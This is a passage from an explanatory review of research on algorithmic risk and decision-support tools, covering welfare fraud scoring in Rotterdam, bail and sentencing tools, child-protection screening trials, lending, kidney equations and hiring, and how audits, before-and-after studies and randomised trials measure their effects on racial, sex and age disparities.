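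Lighthouse Reports obtained the model itself, so it could run a swap test directly. It made two copies of the training data, one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman, and scored both. It counted a person as flagged if their score would have been in the top 10% of the original data. When only sex differed, the model flagged women 1.25 times as often as men. When only the inputs on Dutch proficiency differed, it flagged people with poor Dutch 2.2 times as often as people with good Dutch.

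The journalists also compared groups in the data without holding other characteristics fixed. Parents' share of the high-risk group was 1.7 times their share of the whole dataset. Making everyone a parent of one child increased the number of flags by only 9%, so most of the difference came from characteristics that often go with being a parent, such as having been in a relationship. When the journalists changed several traits together, the effects added up, and a profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as one of a single Dutch man.

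Age influenced the scores most, and younger people got higher scores. Yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same total size would have had about 880. Those 52 were also an unrepresentative group, since some people entered the data through anonymous tips or through campaigns against particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. The model's high scores for young people may therefore reflect whom the city had chosen to investigate more than how young people behave.

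#### What a flag led to

Some people the model flagged only had to send in bank statements or proof of address. Investigators visited others at home and, according to recipients, searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small mistakes could lead to a reduced benefit, a large repayment demand or the loss of the benefit.

Many of these checks were probably unnecessary. In a random sample, about 21% of recipients had broken some rule, intentionally or not. According to internal documents, the model was 50% better than random selection. If that means its flags were correct 50% more often, about 32% of the people it flagged had broken a rule and roughly two thirds had not.

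Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021, two years before Lighthouse Reports published its findings. According to a WIRED and Lighthouse Reports story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, government-backed auditors had found that people couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some inputs could bias its results. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had already changed the inputs four times and had also found bias in its own tests. It now regards the language inputs as an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

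The journalists could not tell whether the groups flagged more often also broke the rules more often, because the city withheld the results of past investigations on privacy grounds. They could therefore report only ratios of selection rates, not error rates. These figures also apply to one version of the model, run on its own training data, although tests on artificial data gave mostly similar results.

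Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have seen the problem before launch by reading the list of inputs. Many of these concerned motherhood, household composition and past partners, and the researchers trace them to old Dutch ideas about which families deserve help. Such a list can warn an agency of a problem, but it doesn't show the size of a disparity, and sometimes not even its direction. In the artificial data, men were slightly more likely than women to be flagged overall, even though being a woman raised a person's score.

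#### France

The French benefits agency CNAF, which as noted earlier has never audited its model for bias, also scores recipients to decide whom to check. The campaign group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code of older versions and reported in 2023 that low income, unemployment, living in a poor neighbourhood, and working while receiving a disability allowance all raised a person's score. The code shows what raises a score, but measuring how often flags were wrong for each group would require the results of the checks.

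#### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Most had a migrant background, according to Global Voices' *If on welfare, better learn Dutch and be a man*. The authority demanded repayments, often of tens of thousands of euros, which left many families in debt. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

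It is hard to say how much of the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal came from software, though people often describe the scandal as a failure of AI. Lighthouse Reports notes that the tax authority used a machine-learned model, among other methods, to choose which parents to investigate, and that the extent of the model's role remains unclear. The Dutch data protection authority criticised the model for using income and whether a person was a Dutch national. Officials then decided how to treat the families, and a milder policy would have done less damage even with the same model.

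The tax authority also kept a fraud register from 2013 to 2020. Van Schie and colleagues report that its entries included nationality, donations to mosques and notes that someone had a "non-western appearance", and that 26,000 people were wrongly accused of tax fraud.

Other Dutch agencies have faced similar complaints. The agency that pays student grants and loans accused students of fraud, and lawyers for 397 of them found that 97% of these clients had a migration background. However, people who hire a lawyer may not be typical of everyone accused.

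### Access to the records

All of these audits depended on someone giving access to the records. Obermeyer and colleagues used a hospital's records and had no contact with the algorithm's maker until they had finished. They couldn't publish patients' data, but they released their code and an artificial dataset that imitates the original.

Pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues its data under a contract. The company had 30 days to review a draft and could require them to remove confidential information, but it couldn't veto the findings. The researchers could not share the data and had to delete it when the contract ended, so nobody else can easily check their results.

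The researchers also lacked some information because pymetrics never had it. Most applicants' race is missing, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask. The data don't show whether employers interviewed or hired anyone, or how well the people hired did their jobs. Clients used the scores in different ways, some dividing applicants into three or five bands, so treating everyone below 0.5 as rejected is an approximation. The researchers consider this reasonable because the average position drew about 2,400 applications and few recruiters could read them all.

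Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years asking dozens of cities for their models and training data, and only Rotterdam handed over a complete model. Rotterdam refused to release the training data and sent charts summarising it instead. In the code behind the charts, the journalists then found individual records, without names, that the city had disclosed by accident.

The audited tools are not a random sample of those in use. An owner that gives outside researchers access may have taken more care than most. Pymetrics, for example, had tried to remove bias from its models. Audits of more secretive owners' tools might therefore find larger disparities. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will make other vendors less willing to share data. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the European Union already does for very large online platforms.

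## Before-and-after studies of tools entering an institution

An audit can measure the disparity in a tool's output, but not whether the gap in people's treatment would be wider or narrower without the tool. To estimate that, researchers need to compare decisions made with and without the tool. Few institutions have run an experiment, so researchers instead use policy changes and cutoffs, such as a law that introduced a tool on a known date or a rule under which people who score 13 are treated differently from people who score 14.

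### Three kinds of comparison

Suppose courts jail 60% of people convicted of theft before they adopt a tool and 50% afterwards. The tool may have caused the fall, but a new police policy or a shortage of cells could have too. Researchers therefore compare these cases with ones the tool doesn't cover. If jailing for other offences fell by 6 percentage points over the same period, they attribute 4 of the 10 points to the tool. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that jailing rates for both kinds of case would have changed by the same amount without the tool. To study inequality, researchers calculate the effect separately for each group. If the tool cut jailing by 4 points for white defendants and 1 point for Black defendants, it widened the gap by 3 points.

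Researchers can also compare people who score just above a tool's cutoff with people who score just below it. The two groups are nearly the same, so a sharp difference in how judges treat them probably comes from the recommendation. This fails if the official filling in the form adjusts scores to get the result they want. Grimon and Mills (2026) point out in *Better Together*, a study of child protection, that the comparison also measures the effect only for people near the cutoff. And since the tool is already in use for both groups, the comparison doesn't show how judges would have treated either group without it.

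Where courts assign cases to judges at random, as in the New York bail research described earlier, researchers can compare how well different judges use the same tool. They have to assume that each judge sees a similar mix of cases.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In July 2002, courts across Virginia began using a points-based score when sentencing people convicted of drug offences, theft and fraud. The state wanted to keep the least risky quarter of them out of jail and prison. If someone scored below the cutoff, the paperwork recommended an alternative punishment, which the judge could ignore.

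*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that offenders just above the tool's cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below it, and their sentences were about 23% longer. But a before-and-after comparison, using offenders the tool didn't cover as a comparison group, found no change in the overall incarceration rate. Judges seem to have become more lenient towards offenders below the cutoff and harsher towards those above it. A researcher who looked only at the cutoff could easily have concluded that the tool reduced incarceration overall.

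There was also no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The score was a weak predictor, with an AUC of 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A machine-learned model with many more inputs reached only 0.59, according to Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023).

Among people for whom the state's guidelines recommended the same prison sentence, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to be rated low risk. Earlier incarceration, employment, sex and marital status contributed most to the racial gap in scores. Being under 30 added 13 points to a person's risk score, more than the nine points added for five or more earlier incarcerations.

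#### Whom judges spared

Judges followed the recommendation for an alternative punishment in only 44% of cases, and their departures from the score showed a pattern. The table compares people with the same risk score, recommended sentence and judge. The percentages are calculated from estimates in the appendix.

| Group | Difference in sentence length |
|---|---|
| Black defendants | 12% longer |
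| Defendants under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Women | 12% shorter |
| Unemployed defendants | 7% shorter |
| Married defendants | 7% shorter |

The racial difference barely changed when Stevenson and Doleac also controlled for a second risk estimate that included race, so the difference doesn't seem to be just a result of judges predicting reoffending better than the score did.

Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because young people are more impulsive and seem less to blame, so judges' leniency towards them is probably not a prediction error either. This is a problem for simulations that count every release of a high-risk defendant as a mistake. It is also a problem for anyone who expects a tool to cut crime by jailing the riskiest people, since many of them are young.

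The tool still raised the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the tool.

The study found no detectable change in the racial gap in sentencing across the state, although it couldn't rule out a 12% relative increase in Black defendants' sentences. Judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly before they had the score. So even though Black defendants did worse on it, the score added less to the racial gap than to the age gap.

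The picture was different among the judges who responded most to the tool, meaning those with an above-median jump at the cutoff. In their courts, Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17% relative to white defendants'. The unequal scores explain part of this, and so does the judges' greater willingness to go easy on white defendants with high scores. It was an exploratory analysis, and judges who embrace a score may differ in other ways from those who don't. (One Virginia judge, asked about the tool, said "I also don't go to psychics".)

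#### If judges had always complied

The effect of full compliance on racial disparities depends on what the recommendation means in practice. In one simulation in the appendix, every low-risk defendant avoids jail and prison. Incarceration falls by 19 percentage points, but by about 3 points less for Black defendants than for white defendants, a difference of borderline statistical significance. In another simulation, low-risk defendants who were facing prison get 12 months in jail instead. Incarceration falls by only 7 points, and the racial difference disappears.

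The racial disparity in scores is the same in both simulations, but it widens the gap in outcomes more in the first because more depends on which side of the cutoff a person falls. The policy in the first simulation would probably also have kept more Black defendants out of jail, so someone who looked only at the gap would choose the policy that helps fewer people. The published version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) describes the choice as one between less incarceration and longer sentences for young people.

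### Bail in Kentucky

Kentucky's judges had used risk scores for decades. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation that defendants who scored 13 or less out of 24, about nine in ten defendants, should not have to pay to leave jail before trial. In the months before the law, judges had released only 32% of these defendants without requiring payment, according to McKay (2025) in *Who decides*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

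Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction because the score was calculated the same way before and after the law. After the law, crossing the line from a score of 13 to 14 changed the rate of release without money bail by 13.7 percentage points. Before the law, crossing it already changed the rate by 6.1 points, because judges saw the label "high risk" for a score of 14 and people on that side of the line more often had a felony conviction. Subtracting the earlier change from the later one leaves 7.6 points for the recommendation itself.

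The law also required judges to consider the risk label, which some may have been ignoring. Albright estimates that judges were already using the label in about four in five cases, and correcting for the rest reduces the effect to 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants who scored 14 were released without money bail, so a 6.2-point change is still large.

#### One recommendation, two results

Across all low and moderate scores, the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants with the same score received about equal treatment. Afterwards, white defendants with low or moderate scores were about 10 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to get lenient bail.

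Most of this happened because some judges followed the recommendation more than others, not because individual judges followed it selectively. For example, one county might have 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and another 100 of each, with one judge in each county. Both judges release 30% of each group without money bail. When a recommendation is introduced, the first judge raises that rate to 50% and the second ignores it. Across the two counties, the rate is now 48% for white defendants and 40% for Black defendants, though each judge treats both groups alike.

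In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful the share is above 30%. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded to the recommendation about 4 points less. When Albright accounted for differences in how each judge responded, three quarters of the racial difference disappeared, and the rest could have been due to chance. Stevenson's earlier work on the same law, which Albright cites, reached a similar conclusion.

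It is unclear why those judges responded less. Albright thinks a recommendation protects judges from blame, because the legislature takes some of it if a released defendant commits a crime. Perhaps judges in more racially mixed places felt less protected. Evidence from Virginia gives some support to the general idea that recommendations protect judges. The state introduced a separate tool for sex offenders that let judges impose longer sentences on high scorers, but sentences for rape nonetheless fell by about 24% on average afterward. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score made leniency easier to defend. Neither study tests whether this protection depends on the race of local defendants.

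Albright's 2025 version of the paper keeps the main result, with an estimated increase in lenient bail of 30% to 40% for cases near the line. It has no section on race, so the racial result comes only from the earlier draft.

### Which overrides help

The evidence from Virginia and Kentucky shows that judges often depart from a tool's recommendations, but not whether doing so improves outcomes. To test this, a researcher can compare a judge's decisions with the tool's at the same release rate, using lenient judges' cases, as described earlier, to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 110 of them miss court or are arrested again. The tool would have released the 800 with the lowest risk scores. If an estimated 96 of those would have missed court or been arrested again, the judge's overrides added an estimated 14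 people to that total. If only 84 of the people the judge released had done so, the overrides would have improved on the tool.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used this approach on bail judges and found that about 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to rely more on relevant information the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events.

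These findings can support both sides of the argument about human review. A court could improve results by limiting most judges' overrides, but it would lose what the best judges add. The results are measured by misconduct before trial, so a judge who spares young defendants out of mercy, as Virginia's judges did, would count as a bad predictor.

Two reviews of the wider research on courts, Viljoen and colleagues (2019) and Lawson and colleagues (2024), found little evidence that risk tools changed racial disparities. They also found few strong studies, so their findings don't show that the tools have no effect. Virginia's statewide result, for example, would count as a null finding, but it is consistent with a sizeable increase in Black defendants' sentences and includes a group of courts where the gap apparently grew.

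### Child protection

American child-protection agencies receive about four million calls a year reporting suspected abuse or neglect, and staff have minutes to decide which families to investigate. Some agencies now give staff a score, based on past records, that predicts how likely a child is to be placed in foster care.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) and Rittenhouse and colleagues (2024) compared decisions made with and without a decision-support tool, using methods close to a before-and-after comparison. According to Grimon and Mills, both studies found that racial disparities in the agencies' interventions shrank, but the results for children's welfare were less clear.

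Child welfare agencies investigate Black children at much higher rates than other children. If an agency starts to investigate fewer Black children, that gap narrows whether the agency is sparing families a pointless and frightening visit or missing children who are being hurt. To tell the difference, researchers need a measure of harm that doesn't come from the agency, such as the hospital records used in a later randomised trial.

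These results also differ from the pattern in Kentucky, since staff kept full discretion and the gap still narrowed. One difference is that Kentucky's elected judges work in separate counties and answer to separate voters, whereas an agency's screening staff all handle calls from the same population. If some screeners are more enthusiastic about a tool than others, that variation is less likely to correlate with the race of the people they screen.

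### Lending

During the pandemic, the American government paid private lenders to issue emergency loans to small firms under the Paycheck Protection Program. The government guaranteed the loans, so lenders had no reason to reject a firm over its risk of default. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) used the program to study how automation affects lending when lenders don't bear the credit risk.

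Black-owned firms got their loans mainly from online lenders with automated processing, especially in places with more racial hostility. This pattern alone doesn't show that automation helped, because firms choose where to apply. Stronger evidence comes from traditional banks that automated their processing partway through the programme and then increased their lending to Black-owned firms. Differences in how firms applied, their existing banking relationships, performance and fraud rates couldn't fully explain the results.

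Automation seems to have helped by giving staff less opportunity to favour certain applicants, making small loans worthwhile for banks, and letting banks serve firms further away. But the software processed paperwork and did not predict who would repay. Most lending tools do make that prediction, and they can have the opposite effect.

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, used data on real American mortgages to simulate who would gain if lenders replaced traditional statistical models with machine learning. They did not study banks that had made the switch. In the simulation, Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain, and the gap in interest rates between groups grew.

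A small example shows why. A lender has two groups of 100 borrowers. In group A, 80 borrowers have a 2% risk of default and 20 have a 10% risk. In group B, 50 have a 2% risk and 50 have a 10% risk. The lender's old model can't tell low-risk borrowers from high-risk ones, so it gives everyone the average risk of 4.8%. A better model separates them, so 80 people in A get a lower interest rate but only 50 in B do. The average risk score used to be the same for both groups, but is now 3.6% for A and 6% for B. Neither model uses race, and every score is more accurate than before.

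Fuster and colleagues found that the machine-learned models' greater flexibility in fitting the link between finances and default played a larger part in this result than their ability to predict borrowers' race from other data. The result is compatible with Blattner and Nelson's finding, described earlier, that more precise scores narrowed the gap in approvals, because the two studies examined different improvements. Blattner and Nelson simulated better information about the borrowers with the noisiest files. Fuster and colleagues examined a more flexible formula without adding information to borrowers' files, which mostly helps people whose files already make them look safe.

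### Kidney transplants

Doctors estimate kidney function by putting a blood test result into an equation. For years, the standard American equation multiplied the estimate by about 1.16 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the research behind it had higher kidney function on average than others with the same test result. This could delay a transplant, because adults start to build up waiting time when their estimate falls to 20 or when they begin dialysis. For example, a Black patient whose estimate would have been 18 without the adjustment was given 20.9, so she had to wait until she was sicker to qualify, while a white patient with an estimate of 18 already qualified.

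A task force of American kidney specialists recommended an equation without race in 2021. The national transplant network then banned race-based estimates of kidney function, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to find Black patients whom the old equation had delayed and credit them with the lost waiting time. By March 2024, according to the Associated Press, more than 14,300 patients had received credit, averaging about two years each.

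Time on the list is an important part of a patient's priority, so this is a large and direct correction. It doesn't measure extra transplants, because the number of donor kidneys didn't change and every patient who moved up moved someone else down. It also doesn't show how much the gap in transplants has narrowed, which depends partly on who gets referred to a transplant centre.

### How long the effects lasted

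Laboratories changed the kidney function formula and hospitals had to review every affected patient, so the correction didn't depend on anyone's enthusiasm. Loan automation didn't either, because it took over a step from staff instead of advising them on it. The court tools only gave advice, which judges can lose interest in over time.

In Virginia, the jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years. In most later years, it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk offenders who got an alternative punishment fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that training and novelty made judges more aware of the tool at first, or that judges tried it and didn't find it useful.

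A racial gap can open when some judges follow a tool's recommendation and others don't, as in Kentucky. If the judges who followed it later stop, the gap may close again, but only because white defendants lose the leniency they had gained. Albright's data end in 2013, too early to show whether this happened there.

Reforms to a score are also hard to evaluate if judges pay little attention to it. In 2013, Virginia revised its score and dropped employment and marital status, two of the inputs that had contributed most to the racial gap. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities in sentencing afterwards. By then, many judges may have been paying so little attention to the score that changing its inputs could not have made a difference.

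## Randomised trials in working institutions

A randomised trial measures how decisions would have gone without the tool, which before-and-after studies have to assume. Researchers randomly choose which cases come with the tool's advice, so the two sets of cases are alike on average, and a difference in decisions too large to be chance can be attributed to the tool.

Most trials estimate the effect of making a tool available, whether or not staff use it. If staff open a tool in 75% of cases, and it prevents four injuries per 1,000 cases in which they open it, the estimated reduction will be three per 1,000 across all cases. Agencies usually need this figure because they can buy a tool more easily than they can make staff use it. But it doesn't measure the accuracy of the tool by itself, or the effect of requiring staff to follow it.

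### Why effects on groups are harder to detect

A trial can be large enough to measure a tool's average effect and still reveal little about inequality. The change in a gap is the difference between the tool's effects on two groups. Each effect comes from only part of the sample, and the errors in both add to the uncertainty. If outcomes vary equally within each group:

standard error of the change in the gap = standard error of the average effect ÷ √[f(1 − f)]

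The standard error measures how far chance typically moves an estimate. When two groups are equal in size, the standard error for the change in the gap between them is twice that for the average effect, so a trial needs four times as many people to measure the change as precisely. If one group makes up only 4% of the sample, the trial needs about 26 times as many. A trial that reports no significant change in a racial gap may therefore have had little chance of detecting one.

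### Bail hearings in Wisconsin

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff in Dane County, Wisconsin, calculated the Public Safety Assessment for people appearing at bail hearings. If the case number ended in an even digit, the judge received a printout with the scores and a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a written promise to return to court. Otherwise the judge saw neither the scores nor the recommendation. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's first year.

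The printout barely changed how often the judge required cash bail (25.2% of cases without it and 25.6% with it). It brought individual decisions slightly closer to the recommendations, which they matched in 70% of cases without the printout and 76% with it. It had no clear overall effect on missed hearings or new crimes.

The next table shows how often the judge required cash bail, calculated from the published counts.

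| Group | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white men | 28.7% | 29.9% |
| White men | 24.1% | 26.6% |
| All men | 26.4% | 28.2% |
| All women | 20.9% | 16.2% |

The gap between non-white and white men shrank by about one percentage point, but the margin of error was about nine points either way, so the score could have narrowed or widened the gap considerably without the trial detecting it.

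The gap between men and women grew from about 5 points to 12, though chance could explain the increase in these raw figures. Among men and women whom Imai and colleagues estimated to be equally risky, the gap widened by a statistically significant amount when they defined risk by new violent crime. That analysis assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the person's later behaviour. It also relies on only 400 women and 109 cases of new violent crime. The result therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that the score made the judge more lenient towards women.

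#### Whether the judge made fewer mistakes

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used the same cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* to test whether the score made the judge more accurate. They counted cash bail as a mistake if the person would have committed no misconduct on a signature bond, and a signature bond as a mistake if the person did commit misconduct. The selective-labels problem arises here too, because nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

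Random assignment solves this problem when comparing the judge's decisions with and without the score. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each half of a trial, and the judge gives 800 in each half a signature bond. Without the score, 600 of the 800 stay out of trouble, and with it 620 do. Because the cases were divided at random, each half should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If 20 more of them got one with the score, about 20 fewer got cash bail they didn't need. The number who got into trouble after getting a signature bond also fell by 20, from 200 to 180. The score therefore prevented about 40 mistakes, even though the total number of mistakes in each half is unknown.

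In the real data, the judge's error rate did not change significantly. Ben-Michael and colleagues found the same when they looked separately at white, non-white, male and female arrestees.

#### The score without the judge

The score recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and its recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions. No cases in the trial were decided by the score alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the range of results consistent with the data. Even at the end of that range most favourable to the score, following it automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. This pattern was strongest for non-white arrestees. For white arrestees and for women, it was not statistically significant when the outcome was a missed hearing or any new crime.

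Whether the judge alone or the score alone decides better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. When the outcome was new violent crime, the judge's unaided decisions were better if an unnecessary cash bail counted at least 0.35 times as much as a signature bond followed by a violent crime. For missed hearings, an unnecessary cash bail had to count at least 1.63 times as much as a signature bond followed by a missed hearing. Below those values, neither was clearly better. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when the researchers gave it the same facts about each person.

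#### One judge

Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge, although papers about it sometimes refer to "judges". The results are therefore evidence about how one person used the score, and another judge might have followed it closely or ignored it. A trial of one judge also can't detect a racial gap like Kentucky's, which came mostly from differences between judges. The published analyses are interim and cover about 40% of the cases enrolled.

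### Child protection in Colorado

Grimon and Mills ran their trial in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022, with about 170 social workers. Teams of about five met on weekday mornings to decide which reported families to investigate. For a randomly chosen half of households, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports.

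The score predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. It relies mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and doesn't use race, ethnicity or the new allegation. Staff could already look up nearly all the same records. They weren't required to consult the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

The researchers measured harm with hospital records from across the state. Injury-related admissions fell by 21%, from about 0.17 per child to 0.13, while the share of children investigated stayed at about 30%. This fall in admissions is the best-known result, but it is not conclusive by itself (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to abuse or neglect gives somewhat stronger evidence. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), and so did not depend on a single component, since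 all six fell. The researchers chose the components in advance but not the method of combining them. Most other methods they tried gave similar results.

The share of children whose harm ranked in the top 1% of the whole sample fell from 1.5% to 0.6%. This would be the most important result if it held up, but the researchers had not planned the test in advance. They detected no change in how often families were reported again or children entered foster care.

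#### Gaps between groups

Without the score, the harm index was higher for Black, Hispanic and low-income children than for others, and higher for girls than for boys. With the score, the estimated gaps were 50% to 80% smaller, but none of these changes was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four groups together, but a software error had caused it.

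Grimon and Mills also asked what someone with no prior view on whether the score would narrow or widen the gaps could conclude from the data. That person could mostly rule out a widening by ethnicity, sex or income, but not by race, because only 170 of the children, just under 4%, were Black.

Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool investigated Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children, while teams with the tool investigated both groups at similar rates. A difference that large is hard to dismiss, but its size is very uncertain because the smallest group in this comparison had only 23 Black children. With 23 children, an investigation rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

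The drop in investigations brought no detectable rise in harm among low-scoring Black children, but there were too few of these children to rule out a rise. The county is also 92% white and richer than the national average, so the result may not hold in a city where Black families make up much of the caseload.

#### How teams improved without following the score

Teams investigated children at about the same rate at every score, whether or not they could see the scores. Yet teams with the tool seem to have chosen better which children to investigate. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the tool, compared with 6% when they did not. Children whom teams decided not to investigate also had less harm afterwards if the team had the tool, although this difference was only of borderline statistical significance. Randomisation had made the two arms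 of the trial similar, so the difference suggests that teams with the tool were better at recognising which children were safe.

The most likely explanation is that the score summarised a family's history, so the team could focus more on the new allegation. Suppose one child has a score of 18 because of old reports, but investigators visited last month and nothing has changed since. Another child scores 6, but the caller describes a new adult in the home and fresh bruises. A team that followed the scores would investigate the first child, although a visit would probably help the second more. In the trial, investigators had already visited 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year. The law also requires an investigation of some allegations, such as sexual abuse, whatever the family's history.

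The teams' notes fit this account. With the tool, teams mentioned siblings or custody, and used words about timing such as "new" or "prior", each about 4 percentage points more often. The tool reduced harm mainly in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills can't rule out the simpler explanation that seeing any score reminded teams to think about the family's history.

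#### An estimate for the algorithm alone

The law did not allow the researchers to let the algorithm decide by itself, so they estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They used the half of the trial in which teams had no tool. If the team's decision matched what the algorithm would have chosen, the child's outcome was already known. For the rest, they had to make assumptions:

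- If a team had investigated a child whom the algorithm would have left alone, they assumed that skipping the visit would have done no harm. This favours the algorithm.
- If a team had left alone a child whom the algorithm would have investigated, they tried a range of values for how much a visit would have helped.

Teams with the tool did better than this favourable estimate for the algorithm, unless visits were assumed to be implausibly effective, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract says people and the algorithm together would outperform automation, which is a stronger claim than this comparison supports.

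The estimate of who would be investigated needs fewer assumptions, because the researchers knew every child's score. Decisions based on the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams investigated without the tool. The score draws on past contact with the agency, so families it has often visited tend to score higher. The extra investigations did not appear to reduce harm in those groups any more than the teams' own choices with the tool did, though this depends on the same assumptions about how much an investigation helps.

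### College admissions

A trial can withhold a score or vary which score people see. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) varied the score for 19,545 applications to a selective American university during the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They trained two models on slightly different sets of past applications. The models were about equally accurate, but they put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each applicant, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random.

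This design avoids the ethical problem of deliberately worsening some applicants' scores. The two models are equally good, so when their scores differ, neither is known to be wrong. If one model places an applicant in the eighth decile and the other in the fifth, the officer sees one of the two results, chosen at random.

Showing admissions officers the higher score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission on average, even when the models disagreed widely. By contrast, people in the laboratory experiment on CVs largely followed a biased tool. But the admissions officers had essays and recommendation letters to weigh, and were trained to make these decisions. The university had also told them to treat the score as a rough guide.

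The result is more reassuring about arbitrary differences between models than about bias. Both models learned from the same university's past decisions. If those decisions disadvantaged some group, both scores probably would too, and choosing between them at random wouldn't reveal it. Every applicant also had a score, so the trial can't show how officers would have decided without one. An average effect near zero could also combine a positive effect for one group with a negative effect for another.

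### Hiring

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes an employer's trial in hiring for white-collar jobs. A model chose some of the applicants to interview, and human screeners chose the others. The model's candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interview and get an offer. The gains came mainly from unconventional applicants, such as those from less prestigious colleges or without a referral from an employee.

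Cowgill's explanation is that the firm's earlier screeners were inconsistent. They usually rejected such applicants but sometimes let one through, and the model could learn from how well those few did. If the screeners had rejected every such applicant, the model would have had no successes to learn from and would probably have copied the bias.

In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel tested an AI system that interviewed job applicants by voice. About 70,000 applicants were interviewed by a person, by the AI, or by whichever they preferred, and human recruiters made every hiring decision. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers. Of the applicants who had a choice, 78% picked the AI, and those with lower test scores were more likely to pick it.

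Both trials suggest that a tool can help applicants whom recruiters might otherwise overlook. But these results concern averages, education and test scores, so they don't show whether gaps by race or sex narrowed. A gap could widen even as total offers rose if the group already ahead gained more.

### How repeated use changes what a trial measures

Using a decision-support tool in one case can affect the next, because the same judge or doctor handles both and may change with experience. She might come to trust the tool too much, start ignoring its alerts, or learn when it tends to be wrong. Drug trials don't usually have this problem, since a drug given to one patient doesn't usually affect the next. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) separates four effects that a single average can mix together.

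Suppose a caseworker would make the following number of correct decisions per 100 cases after a year, depending on her experience with a tool:

| Past year | Now | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | Without it | 70 |
| Without the tool | With it | 78 |
| With the tool | With it | 74 |
| With the tool | Without it | 65 |

The immediate effect of getting the tool is a gain of 8. The habituation effect, from having used it for a year, is a loss of 4, perhaps because she has stopped checking its advice. The global effect is the sum of these, a gain of 4, which is what an agency would get from using the tool permanently. The skilling effect is the change in her unaided decisions after a year with the tool, here a loss of 5.

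A trial that gives her the tool in a random half of her cases may measure none of these. If seeing it in half of her cases changes her as much as seeing it in all of them, the trial compares 74 with 65, for a gain of 9. This is more than twice the global effect, because her decisions without the tool no longer show how she worked before it arrived. The trial can also understate the benefit if she learns something useful from the tool and applies it to every case, which makes the two halves more alike.

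The Wisconsin and Colorado trials were both open to this problem, since the same people decided cases with and without the score. Imai and colleagues found no sign that the judge's decisions depended on how many people had come with a score on the previous hearing day. But their simulations suggest that their check for this could reliably detect only large effects, such as ones that more than doubled the odds of a harsher decision. In Colorado, the reduction in harm was similar across the first three quarters of the trial and absent in the last, possibly because the children reported last had less time to appear in the hospital records.

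Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomising decision-makers instead of cases. Some would always have the tool, some would never have it, and others would gain or lose it at different times. A researcher could then estimate all four effects. To study inequality, she could estimate each effect separately for different social groups. She could then find out, for example, whether staff who grow tired of a tool stop using it mainly for certain groups.

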